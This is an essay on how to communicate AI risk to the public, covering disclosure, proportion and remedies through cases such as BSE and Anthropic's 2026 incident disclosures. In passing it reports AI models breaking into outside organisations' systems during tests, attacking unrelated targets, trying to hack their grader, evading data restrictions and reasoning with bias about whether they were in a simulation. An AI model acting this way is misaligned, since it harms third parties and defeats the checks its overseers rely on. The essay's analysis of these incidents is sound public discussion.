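# Speaking responsibly in public about AI risk: disclosure, proportion and remedies

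## Who warns about AI, and the three norms they are held to

Public communication about AI risk means telling people outside the field what harms artificial intelligence may cause, how likely those harms are and what anyone can do about them. It includes reassurance as well as warnings. A communicator is anyone who takes part, whether a company, an official, a campaign group, a scientist, an employee, a journalist or an online creator. Warnings about AI predate the AI industry. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and within a decade another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions both men alongside a newer kind of speaker,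 the chief executive who warns about what his own company is building.

Researchers who study risk often sort the people in a dispute by their role. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces a scheme that the researcher Palmlund drew up for climate change. Its roles are the people who generate the risk, those who bear it, the bearers' advocates, the scientists who study the risk, the governments that arbitrate and the media that inform. With AI, the developers generate the risk and nearly everyone bears it. The scheme fits AI only loosely, because one communicator often holds two roles. The head of an AI company may both generate the risk and warn of it, and a government may regulate AI while competing with other governments to have more of it.

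AI companies know the most about the dangers of their models, and usually learn of them first. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, days after OpenAI disclosed that its system had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. A company can also change a model or hold it back, but it profits from selling it. An employee may see the same evidence but can do little beyond speaking up or leaving, and has a salary to lose. Officials can compel disclosure and write rules, but they rely on companies for much of the technical detail, and they also want economic growth and an advantage over rival states.

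Scientists outside the companies can test claims and publish the results, but they rarely see unreleased models. Campaign groups are good at organising people, but they work mostly from public material and towards a policy they already favour. Online creators can reach a large audience without an editor, but they earn money by holding its attention. Journalists can check one speaker's account against another's, but they need access to the people they cover. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) describes that access as embargoed information, briefings, events and product demonstrations, and discloses an earlier job in technology communications. Such disclosures let an audience allow for a conflict of interest, a stake in the outcome that could bias what a communicator says or leaves out.

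### Risk and the three norms

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying the two. A one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring a million people has the same expected toll, 1,000 injuries, as the certainty of injuring 1,000. Someone warning about the certain harm can just give the number of injuries, but someone warning about the unlikely one has to give both the number and the odds, because an audience that hears only "a million" or only "one in a thousand" will misjudge the danger.

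Present harms are those already happening, such as deepfake fraud or a chatbot encouraging a teenager to commit suicide. Catastrophic risks involve damage on a far larger scale, such as millions of deaths from a disease that criminals design with AI's help. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The evidence gets weaker from the first category to the last, because present harms have victims, court cases and records, while nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction by counting past extinctions.

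Audiences and critics hold communicators to three norms:

- Disclosure: do not withhold information about harms that the audience needs in order to judge or act.
- Proportion: make the message as alarming as the likelihood, severity and certainty of the danger warrant.
- Remedy: say what action could reduce the risk, and who can take it.

The disclosure norm covers only material information, meaning information that would change what a reasonable member of the audience believes or does. Speakers can break the proportion norm in two ways. Catastrophising presents the worst outcome as more likely, closer or harder to avoid than the speaker's evidence supports, and false reassurance presents a risk as smaller or better controlled than the evidence supports. Both depend on the evidence the speaker had at the time. Someone who predicts a disaster without good grounds has catastrophised even if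 the disaster happens, and an official who calls a plant safe without checking has given false reassurance even if it never leaks.

### Where the norms come from

The norms developed during arguments over chemical plants, nuclear power and toxic waste. Through the 1970s and into the 1980s, many agencies and companies treated public alarm as a mistake and assumed that people would accept the experts' conclusion once they saw the experts' numbers. The US National Research Council rejected that view in its 1989 report *Improving Risk Communication*. The report defined risk communication as "an interactive process of exchange of information and opinion" (quoted in *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*). Under the council's new standard, a message can succeed without persuading anyone to share the speaker's view, provided that people understand the issue better and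 feel adequately informed within the limits of what is known.

A year earlier, the US Environmental Protection Agency published seven rules by Vincent Covello and Frederick Allen, who told officials to accept the public as a partner, plan and evaluate their efforts, listen, be honest and open, work with other credible sources, meet the needs of the media, and speak clearly and with compassion. Their detailed advice under these rules includes all three norms. Speakers should share more information rather than less when in doubt, neither minimise nor exaggerate the risk, and discuss what people are doing or could do about it. Covello and Allen added that speakers should promise only what they can deliver.

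Emergency planners gave the remedy norm more weight. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention includes "promote action" among the six principles of its crisis guidance, reasoning that a useful task calms people and restores some sense of control. This works well for a flood or a contaminated water supply, where residents can leave or boil the water, but less easily for AI, where mostly companies and governments can take the useful actions. Solutions journalism, a movement that the Solutions Journalism Network has promoted since 2013, brought a similar idea into reporting. Its practitioners cover responses to a problem as rigorously as the problem itself, including the evidence that a response works and its shortcomings.

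Risk communication never fully moved from persuading the public to informing it. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* lists changing people's behaviour as one of its four functions, alongside improving understanding, building trust in institutions and giving people a part in decisions. The review advises against a goal as vague as informing people about AI risk, and suggests informing them so that they choose careers that reduce it. Readers who want a neutral account might object to that goal, though campaigners will find it sensible. The review also notes that most of the research concerns regulators and health professionals, whose job is to protect the people they address. AI companies and pressure groups have a different relationship with their audiences, so the case for holding them to the same norms rests partly on analogy.

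Advice on discussing AI risk follows the older rules closely. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a public statement on extinction risk that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed. Its short guide, *How to discuss AI Risks*, is for people who want to raise the subject in conversation. It recommends starting from shared values, such as the wish for technology that works as intended, and replacing jargon such as "alignment" with plain phrases such as "keeping AIs under human control". On proportion, it advises speakers to "avoid hyperbole" and to discuss real incidents before future systems. They should also admit uncertainty, listen before they explain, and avoid scaremongering, because "if you offer no source of hope" people will feel hopeless. The guide suggests telling people that they can write to their elected representatives. It doesn't mention declaring one's own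 interests, an omission that matters more for companies than for people talking with friends. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, set out similar rules from inside the industry.

People who accept the norm of proportion can still disagree about what it requires. *How to discuss AI Risks* treats extinction as a possibility that a careful speaker should build up to. *Responsible science communication can be a catalyst for trust in technology*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, treats talk of extinction as hyperbole that distracts from more immediate risks, such as AI's potential to deepen inequality. It also complains that a much-repeated claim about what half of AI researchers believe came from a survey of only 162 people, which is easy to check. Its judgement that extinction is unlikely is less convincing now, because it rests on a picture of AI from the time of GPT-4,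 before models could break into other organisations' computers.

### The warnings of September 2026

These disagreements became front-page news in September 2026. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that early in the month Altman and other OpenAI leaders said AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs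 are gambling with our lives* (2026) dates Hubinger's reply to 9 September, while *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) dates the warnings from Anthropic's current and former staff to the 8th. On Saturday 12 September, according to the Associated Press, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds advanced models, agreed with him.

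Others dismissed the warnings just as quickly. President Trump rejected fears of extinction on 10 September. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI "czar" until March, answered Amodei the same day. He told the companies to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). On 14 September Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, while Huang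 was on stage at a conference, and called the whole thing "a hoax". Huang's own view was more mixed. He said that predictions of the end of the world were "not grounded in science", but he praised Coxon's courage and wanted people to take whistleblowers seriously (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*).

Almost every prominent speaker had a stake. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nvidia supplies the chips used in that race, and Trump wanted to keep the American lead over China. A stake is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true. The sociologist Ortwin Renn separates disputes over technical facts, where more information helps, from disputes over trust and over values, which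 call for dialogue and fair representation of the people affected. The argument of September 2026 involved all three kinds of dispute. More test results from Anthropic might have helped establish what its models could do, but they could hardly have settled Karpf's question of who should be in charge.

### How the norms conflict

Hubinger's reply met the disclosure norm about as fully as a short post can, because the person responsible for the work told the public, by name, that it was not on track. The post also gave ordinary readers a reason to be afraid and nothing to do about it. Psychologists call a message a fear appeal if it tries to change beliefs or behaviour by describing a threat. Efficacy is their term for the audience's belief that a proposed action works and that they, or institutions they can influence, can carry it out. A disclosure can frighten people without being designed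 as a fear appeal and without giving them any sense of efficacy. Franzen cites a chart from the polling firm Blue Rose Research, dated 9 September, in which 64% of about 2,300 respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The chart is poor evidence that the warnings caused the fear, because its date leaves almost no time for Coxon's resignation to have had an effect and critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI.

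Spreading true information can sometimes enable harm, and such information is called an information hazard. When Anthropic announced in September that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, the public had reason to know about the attempt, but details of the method would mainly have helped others to try it.

A calm account can mislead by omission. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and cost little. A communicator who stopped there would have said nothing false, but the audience would not have learned that the AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Shortening can also make a warning more alarming. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months, given the pace of progress, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the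 internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The Associated Press kept a condition, reporting that this might happen unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Franzen's summary left out the condition and said that AI could potentially take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Trump's "won't happen" is also unconditional. The Associated Press reported that "No one knows" whether fears of a cataclysm are reasonable. By that standard, flat confidence is out of proportion whether it alarms or reassures people.

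Remedies offered to give hope can promise too much or go out of date. *How to discuss AI Risks* reassures readers that the US AI Safety Institute is testing major models before release, but the government renamed the institute in 2025 and changed its emphasis. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but that depends on rival companies also slowing down and on everyone using the time well. He has a good reason to offer a remedy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do, and that a warning which gives disaster fixed odds is therefore inaccurate as well as discouraging. Yet a strict rule against raising a danger without a solution would have kept Hubinger quiet, because he had none. A more workable version of the norm lets a speaker say that nobody yet knows how to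 control such a system, and name the companies and governments that could hold it back until somebody does.

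## Deciding what must be disclosed

A communicator who accepts the disclosure norm still has to decide which facts it covers. A company that tests a model for a month ends up with thousands of results, and a journalist with one leaked report has to leave most of it out. Readers who received everything would struggle to find the part that mattered to them. The decision is easier to make, and to defend later, in this order:

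1. List what the speaker knows about: harms, test results, incidents, near misses, gaps in knowledge and the speaker's own interests.
2. Pick out the material items.
3. Ask whether publishing any detail would help somebody to cause harm.
4. Choose when to publish and whom to tell.
5. Record what the speaker is withholding, and why.

The list comes first because people who start from the message they want to send tend to remember the facts that suit it. Near misses are especially easy to leave out because they do little harm. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published two of its own in August. In March, attackers had stolen an access key and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, others had probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believed that nobody had obtained sensitive information. An evaluator that holds AI companies' secrets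 has an obvious reason to keep quiet about such incidents, even though a company would want to know about them before trusting it with more.

Disclosures should also include gaps in knowledge. After its models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic acknowledged that it had never run a cybersecurity test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Readers learn more from that admission than from a general assurance that the company tests its models thoroughly.

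### Which facts are material

One way to apply the materiality test is to imagine two reasonable readers, one who knows the fact and one who doesn't, and ask whether they would believe or do different things. The answer depends on who the readers are and what they have to decide.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the report's private version, which METR had read and in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

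The difference between 1.97 and 2 wouldn't change anyone's mind, but learning that Anthropic was unsure whether the figure was below 2 might. A reader of the public sentence would conclude that Anthropic knew it was, while a reader of the private one would conclude that it wasn't sure. This matters to anyone deciding when to regulate AI that helps to build AI, though not to someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

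Facts that are minor individually can be material together. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models submitting a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, and getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Together, though, they suggest that the models look for ways around limits, which a business would want to know before giving an AI agent access to its accounts.

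### The argument from consent and self-government

Someone who imposes a risk on others without telling them takes away their chance to avoid it, refuse it or ask for something in return. Nobody can individually refuse to live in a world with advanced AI the way a patient can refuse an operation, so consent to AI has to work mostly through elections, laws and public argument. People can't use those to control a danger they haven't heard of. On this view, companies and officials owe the public the material facts even if those facts make people less cooperative.

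In *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy*, Williams-Jones (2026) applies the same reasoning to public institutions generally. Institutions often value transparency because it wins trust, and trust because it wins compliance, which Williams-Jones says "gets the ethics backwards". Bad news often lowers trust, so a speaker who discloses only to win trust has a reason to publish only the good news.

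In *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014) considered what scientists owe policymakers and an attentive public, using sea-level rise as a case study. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected a rise of between 18 and 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and West Antarctica, because the scientists did not know how to estimate it. The panel stated the omission, but anyone who read only the numbers could badly underestimate the danger.

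Keohane and colleagues propose five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a clear account of how uncertain the conclusions are. They regard some of these as valuable in themselves and others as means to an end, and they think scientists may trade off the second kind against each other. The panel's range was precise, but someone planning a sea wall needed at least a rough account of the ice. An AI company makes a similar choice when it reports the dangers it can measure and says little about those it has no test for.

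### The argument that openness can mislead

In 2018 the philosopher Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, argued that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. On his account, a layperson who believes that the climate is warming has rarely checked the evidence or judged the character of a particular scientist. She assumes that scientific institutions accept a claim only when it meets their standards of evidence, and that a claim which meets those standards is good enough for her. If both assumptions are correct, her belief is well founded whatever the individual scientist privately thinks.

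Openness can do damage if a reader has false ideas about how science works. She may imagine that good scientists never quarrel, discard data or choose how to present a graph. In 2009 somebody published stolen emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, one of whom had written about using a "trick" to prepare a graph. Several inquiries cleared the researchers of fraud, but many readers had already concluded that the science was corrupt. They had judged fairly ordinary scientific work against an imaginary ideal and lost confidence in a correct conclusion.

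Moore (2018) replied that experts often distrust the public without good grounds. He cites a survey published in 1961, in which about 90% of doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, partly because of unsubstantiated fears that the patients would kill themselves. When researchers repeated the survey in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. A doctor in 1961 could have used John's argument to defend the silence, claiming that the diagnosis would mislead patients because they had false ideas about cancer. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position, reading it as permission for experts to lie to keep the public's trust.

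John's point doesn't require anything so drastic. In *To better enable others to avoid being misled when trying to learn*, the statistician Keith O'Rourke (2018) observed that only a superficial reading reduces John's point to the claim that honesty isn't always the best policy. Raw test results can mislead. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of one of its incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. A reader who saw only that figure might think the model harms its users four times out of five. But an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic did not know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. The company published the figure with those qualifications, which deals with the misunderstanding John worries about and leaves the reader better informed than silence would.

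His argument is weaker for AI companies than for climate scientists, because it depends on an institution whose checks deserve deference. Climate science has had decades of peer review and competing research groups. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says the science of losing control of AI can "generously" be called "nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, so a layperson can't assume that a company's reassurance has passed a reliable check.

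Cotra, who works with METR and so has some stake in how people judge outside evaluators, wants investigators to publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, scientists without a financial interest could form their own views, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She admits that her own group fell short by withholding the prompts and code behind its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

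### Hiding a risk to prevent alarm

Officials who keep quiet about a danger often do so because they fear a panic. British governments did this with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which vets identified in cattle in 1986. For years ministers told the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably passed to humans. The human form has killed 178 people in Britain.

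The BSE Inquiry (2000), a 30-month public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, found that the government did not lie about BSE. Ministers believed the risk to humans was remote and, anxious to prevent an alarmist over-reaction, ran a campaign of reassurance that the inquiry judged a mistake. They also introduced precautions in case BSE did threaten human life, but didn't explain that possibility to the public or to the people who had to carry them out. A slaughterhouse worker who doesn't know that a rule may save lives has less reason to follow it carefully.

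A change in experts' estimate of a risk can be material even when every fact behind it is already public. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that officials had failed to tell the public that human infection now looked more likely. They had not concealed the growing evidence that BSE behaved differently from scrapie, an old disease of sheep that does not seem to infect people. In May 1990, for instance, the public learned that a cat had died of a similar disease, but within days the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras.

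The officials wanted to protect beef exports as well as prevent a panic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*. They also found the reassurance easy to believe. The inquiry wrote that "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen", as quoted in The Independent's *Public misled over BSE*. It found that expert committees had repeatedly watered down their assessments of risk for fear of alarming people, and advised them not to. The reassurance did not save the exports, because the European Union banned British beef a week after the announcement of March 1996.

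The BSE case isn't proof that reassurance always fails, because nobody would have spent 30 months investigating what ministers said if the disease had turned out to be harmless to humans. But wider research also suggests that officials worry too much about panic. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess reviewed studies of disasters in which people mostly behaved sensibly and helped one another. Drawing partly on their own research on the 2001 anthrax letters, they argued that elites fear panic, sometimes cause it, and sometimes panic themselves. An official who expects panic may withhold information that people need to protect themselves, leaving them to rely on rumour.

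Panic in this research means something like fleeing or fighting for safety without regard for others. David Sacks used the word more loosely about the argument over AI. The disaster studies mostly cover sudden physical dangers, so they don't show that people will take news of a slow, uncertain threat calmly, and frightened investors can do damage without fleeing or fighting. Still, a speaker who wants to withhold information about a risk for fear of panic should be able to say what harmful behaviour they expect, and from whom.

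### Anthropic's disclosures of 2026

AI companies also have to decide how long to investigate before they speak. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic began to search its own records on the 23rd, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found three incidents by the 24th. It tried to notify the three affected organisations on the 27th, reaching two of them, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on the 30th. The company gave the number of test runs it had reviewed (141,006), identified the models involved, and explained that they had internet access because of a misunderstanding with a testing contractor. It also described the most serious damage, in which a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. To protect the victims, it withheld their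 names and most of the records of the models' behaviour.

Publication came quickly, a week after discovery, but discovery had taken much longer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed the break-ins until that week. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that the earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic had started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and Casar saw no sign that its own systems would ever have caught the problem. He also objected that Anthropic had refused to release the logs and had not confirmed that there were only three incidents.

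The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared the two companies by who knew what, and when. OpenAI took roughly a week to trace the activity to its own testing, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. Anthropic took months to notice, but it warned its victims before they had noticed anything. OpenAI could have known sooner. Casar pointed out that one of its teams had seen the models communicating without permission as early as late May, and that nobody had passed on how significant this was. A company can't disclose what its own staff have dismissed as a minor oddity, which is another reason to put near misses on the list.

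On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its July search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of records. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for an investigation by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Reuters noted that Anthropic said little about the fourth incident beyond its date, the model and the fact that it had told everyone affected.

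The company also withdrew its July explanation that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more in the testing set-up than in the models. The models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, which seemed to support that explanation. By 31 August, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was already treating the incidents as partly failures of alignment. In September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said, and explained that it had wanted to publish quickly.

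The victims needed to hear about the break-ins at once, but a theory of why the models had done it could wait. The July post would have held up better if Anthropic had given the facts and left the cause open. Readers also had reason to be wary of the early theory, because it was the one that reflected better on the product.

The September account also disclosed that Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises meant to teach it to respect limits. The company chose the version without them because employees found it more usable, and now believed that leaving out the exercises had been a mistake. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this themselves, and it bears directly on whether a company under commercial pressure will put safety first.

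Outside testers can disclose an incident before the company has finished analysing it. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) eleven weeks later, on 23 October. In the meantime, the public had the basic facts and Anthropic had time to work on the explanation.

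### Research that companies stop or hold back

A company can also avoid having anything to disclose by ending the research. US school districts suing Meta alleged, in court filings that became public in November 2025, that the company had done this with a study called Project Mercury. In 2020 Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of giving up Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filings, Meta then ended the work and blamed the results on the existing media narrative about the company, although some of its staff thought the findings were valid. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs relied on cherry-picked quotations.

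The complaint about method has some merit. People know when they have given up Facebook and may report feeling better because they expect to. But the result was plausible. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in their well-being (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Meta could have published its own result, explained the flaw, and let other researchers judge how much it mattered.

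The allegations against OpenAI concern its research on jobs and the economy. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research showing that AI could harm the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that a company that releases AI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. A spokesman said the team did rigorous work on both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause.

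Kwon's argument is a reason for OpenAI to do more than publish, but not to publish less, since people who might lose their jobs could use the research whether or not OpenAI had a solution ready. Outsiders can't settle the factual dispute because they can't tell whether any unpublished papers exist. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering trials before they know the results, so that everyone can see when a result hasn't been published. An AI company could do the same with its studies of jobs or mental health.

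### When details are dangerous

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of information hazard. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. A general idea can be dangerous even without the data. Discussing an idea that is already public can also be dangerous, because it may draw the attention of someone who would use it.

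Security researchers handle the first problem with a routine they call coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately, allows it a fixed time to repair the flaw, and then publishes. Project Zero, a team at Google, allows 90 days. The deadline gives the maker time to protect its users but stops it from delaying indefinitely. In July 2025 Project Zero also began to announce the affected product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, while still withholding the technical details.

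The same idea gives AI communicators a working rule, which is to disclose that a hazard exists but not how to exploit it. Most people need to know how serious a danger is, whom it threatens and who is responsible for dealing with it, but very few need the method. Anthropic followed this rule in October 2026, when it described its models' lesser misbehaviour on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic told each agency and briefed the White House, but it did not publicly name any of the organisations and kept the descriptions short, at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

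The rule fails when just knowing that a hazard exists helps an attacker. In 2004 the journalist Alan Cullison described in *The Atlantic* a computer that al-Qaeda's leaders had used in Kabul. It held a 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies repeatedly expressed concern that they were simple to make. The officials who raised that concern had given no instructions for making the weapons, but they could have discussed the danger without stressing how easy it was to make them. People who warn about AI and biological weapons can do the same. Capable AI makes the problem worse for software, because an attacker who learns which product has a flaw can have a model look for it.

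Coordinated disclosure also assumes that somebody can fix the problem before the deadline. A software maker can usually repair a flaw within 90 days, but no company can be sure of fixing a model's recklessness in that time, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in its own model. Since a fix could take years, it is better in such cases to publish once the people in immediate danger have had time to protect themselves.

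Withholding details, even when justified, keeps outsiders from checking the rest of the account. Anthropic assured Casar that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented all three July incidents. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could test that claim without the logs. In September Anthropic released the full record of the most serious case, which involved Mythos 5, letting other researchers examine at least part of the company's analysis.

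### Choosing the audience and recording what is withheld

Subject to any legal deadlines, a sensible order is to tell the people in immediate danger first, then anyone who can reduce the danger, and then the public. Details too dangerous to make public can still go to a regulator, an outside evaluator or a committee of legislators.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the public these conclusions but reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative,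 because it could "accelerate other AI developers". The rule about recipes fails here in another way, since evidence of how AI speeds up research may also show rivals how to speed up theirs. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic's reason is partly safety and partly money. Faster rivals would make the race more dangerous, and Anthropic would also lose its lead. An outsider can't tell how much each motive counted, so a record of what the company withheld matters more here than it would for a virus sequence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It had also kept the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and in this case they did.

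Other evaluations had simpler records of what was cut. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, and that it had cut nothing. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. When readers asked about METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the cuts: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of them affected the conclusions. A record like Sato's takes a few lines and reveals nothing dangerous, so communicators should have a good reason if they don't publish one.

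Readers can learn from a record that something is missing, but not whether the speaker was right to leave it out. In November 2026 the House of Commons committee that covers business and technology asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Pip White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter of the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but saw no reason why a committee of Parliament could not read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

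## Saying how likely and how severe a risk is

Once communicators have decided to disclose a danger, they have to say how big it is. "There is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe" sounds precise, but a listener couldn't do much with it. An estimate informs people only when it includes five things:

1. The exact event: what would happen, and how many people it would harm.
2. The period: by what date it might happen.
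3. The conditions: what the speaker assumes about future models, laws and the behaviour of companies.
4. The owner: whose estimate it is.
5. The basis: whether the figure comes from records, a calculation or personal judgement, and how firm that basis is.

All five tend to drop out as people repeat an estimate. People often describe the event only as "doom". Researchers call their estimates "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some of them mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

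Estimates from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, show how much this matters. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Longterm Wiki records this figure and notes that he carefully distinguishes takeover from extinction. He gave 46% for a much broader event, in which humanity irreversibly damages its future, by any means, within ten years of building powerful AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes only the 46%, in a list it introduces as estimates of extinction risk. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes Christiano as giving a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Someone who saw these figures separately might think Christiano kept changing his mind.

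The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute mistakenly reported as the probability of the scenario itself. After readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, it went back to the wording of the question.

Reports of a risk estimate can easily omit the conditions attached to it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk by Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They borrowed a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, but told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer was between 40 and 60% before the talk and between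 60 and 80% after it, compared with 5% among the researchers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the added condition may have raised the answers, and that people who choose to attend such a talk aren't typical. The headline "Harvard audience sees 70% risk" would omit both the condition and the talk.

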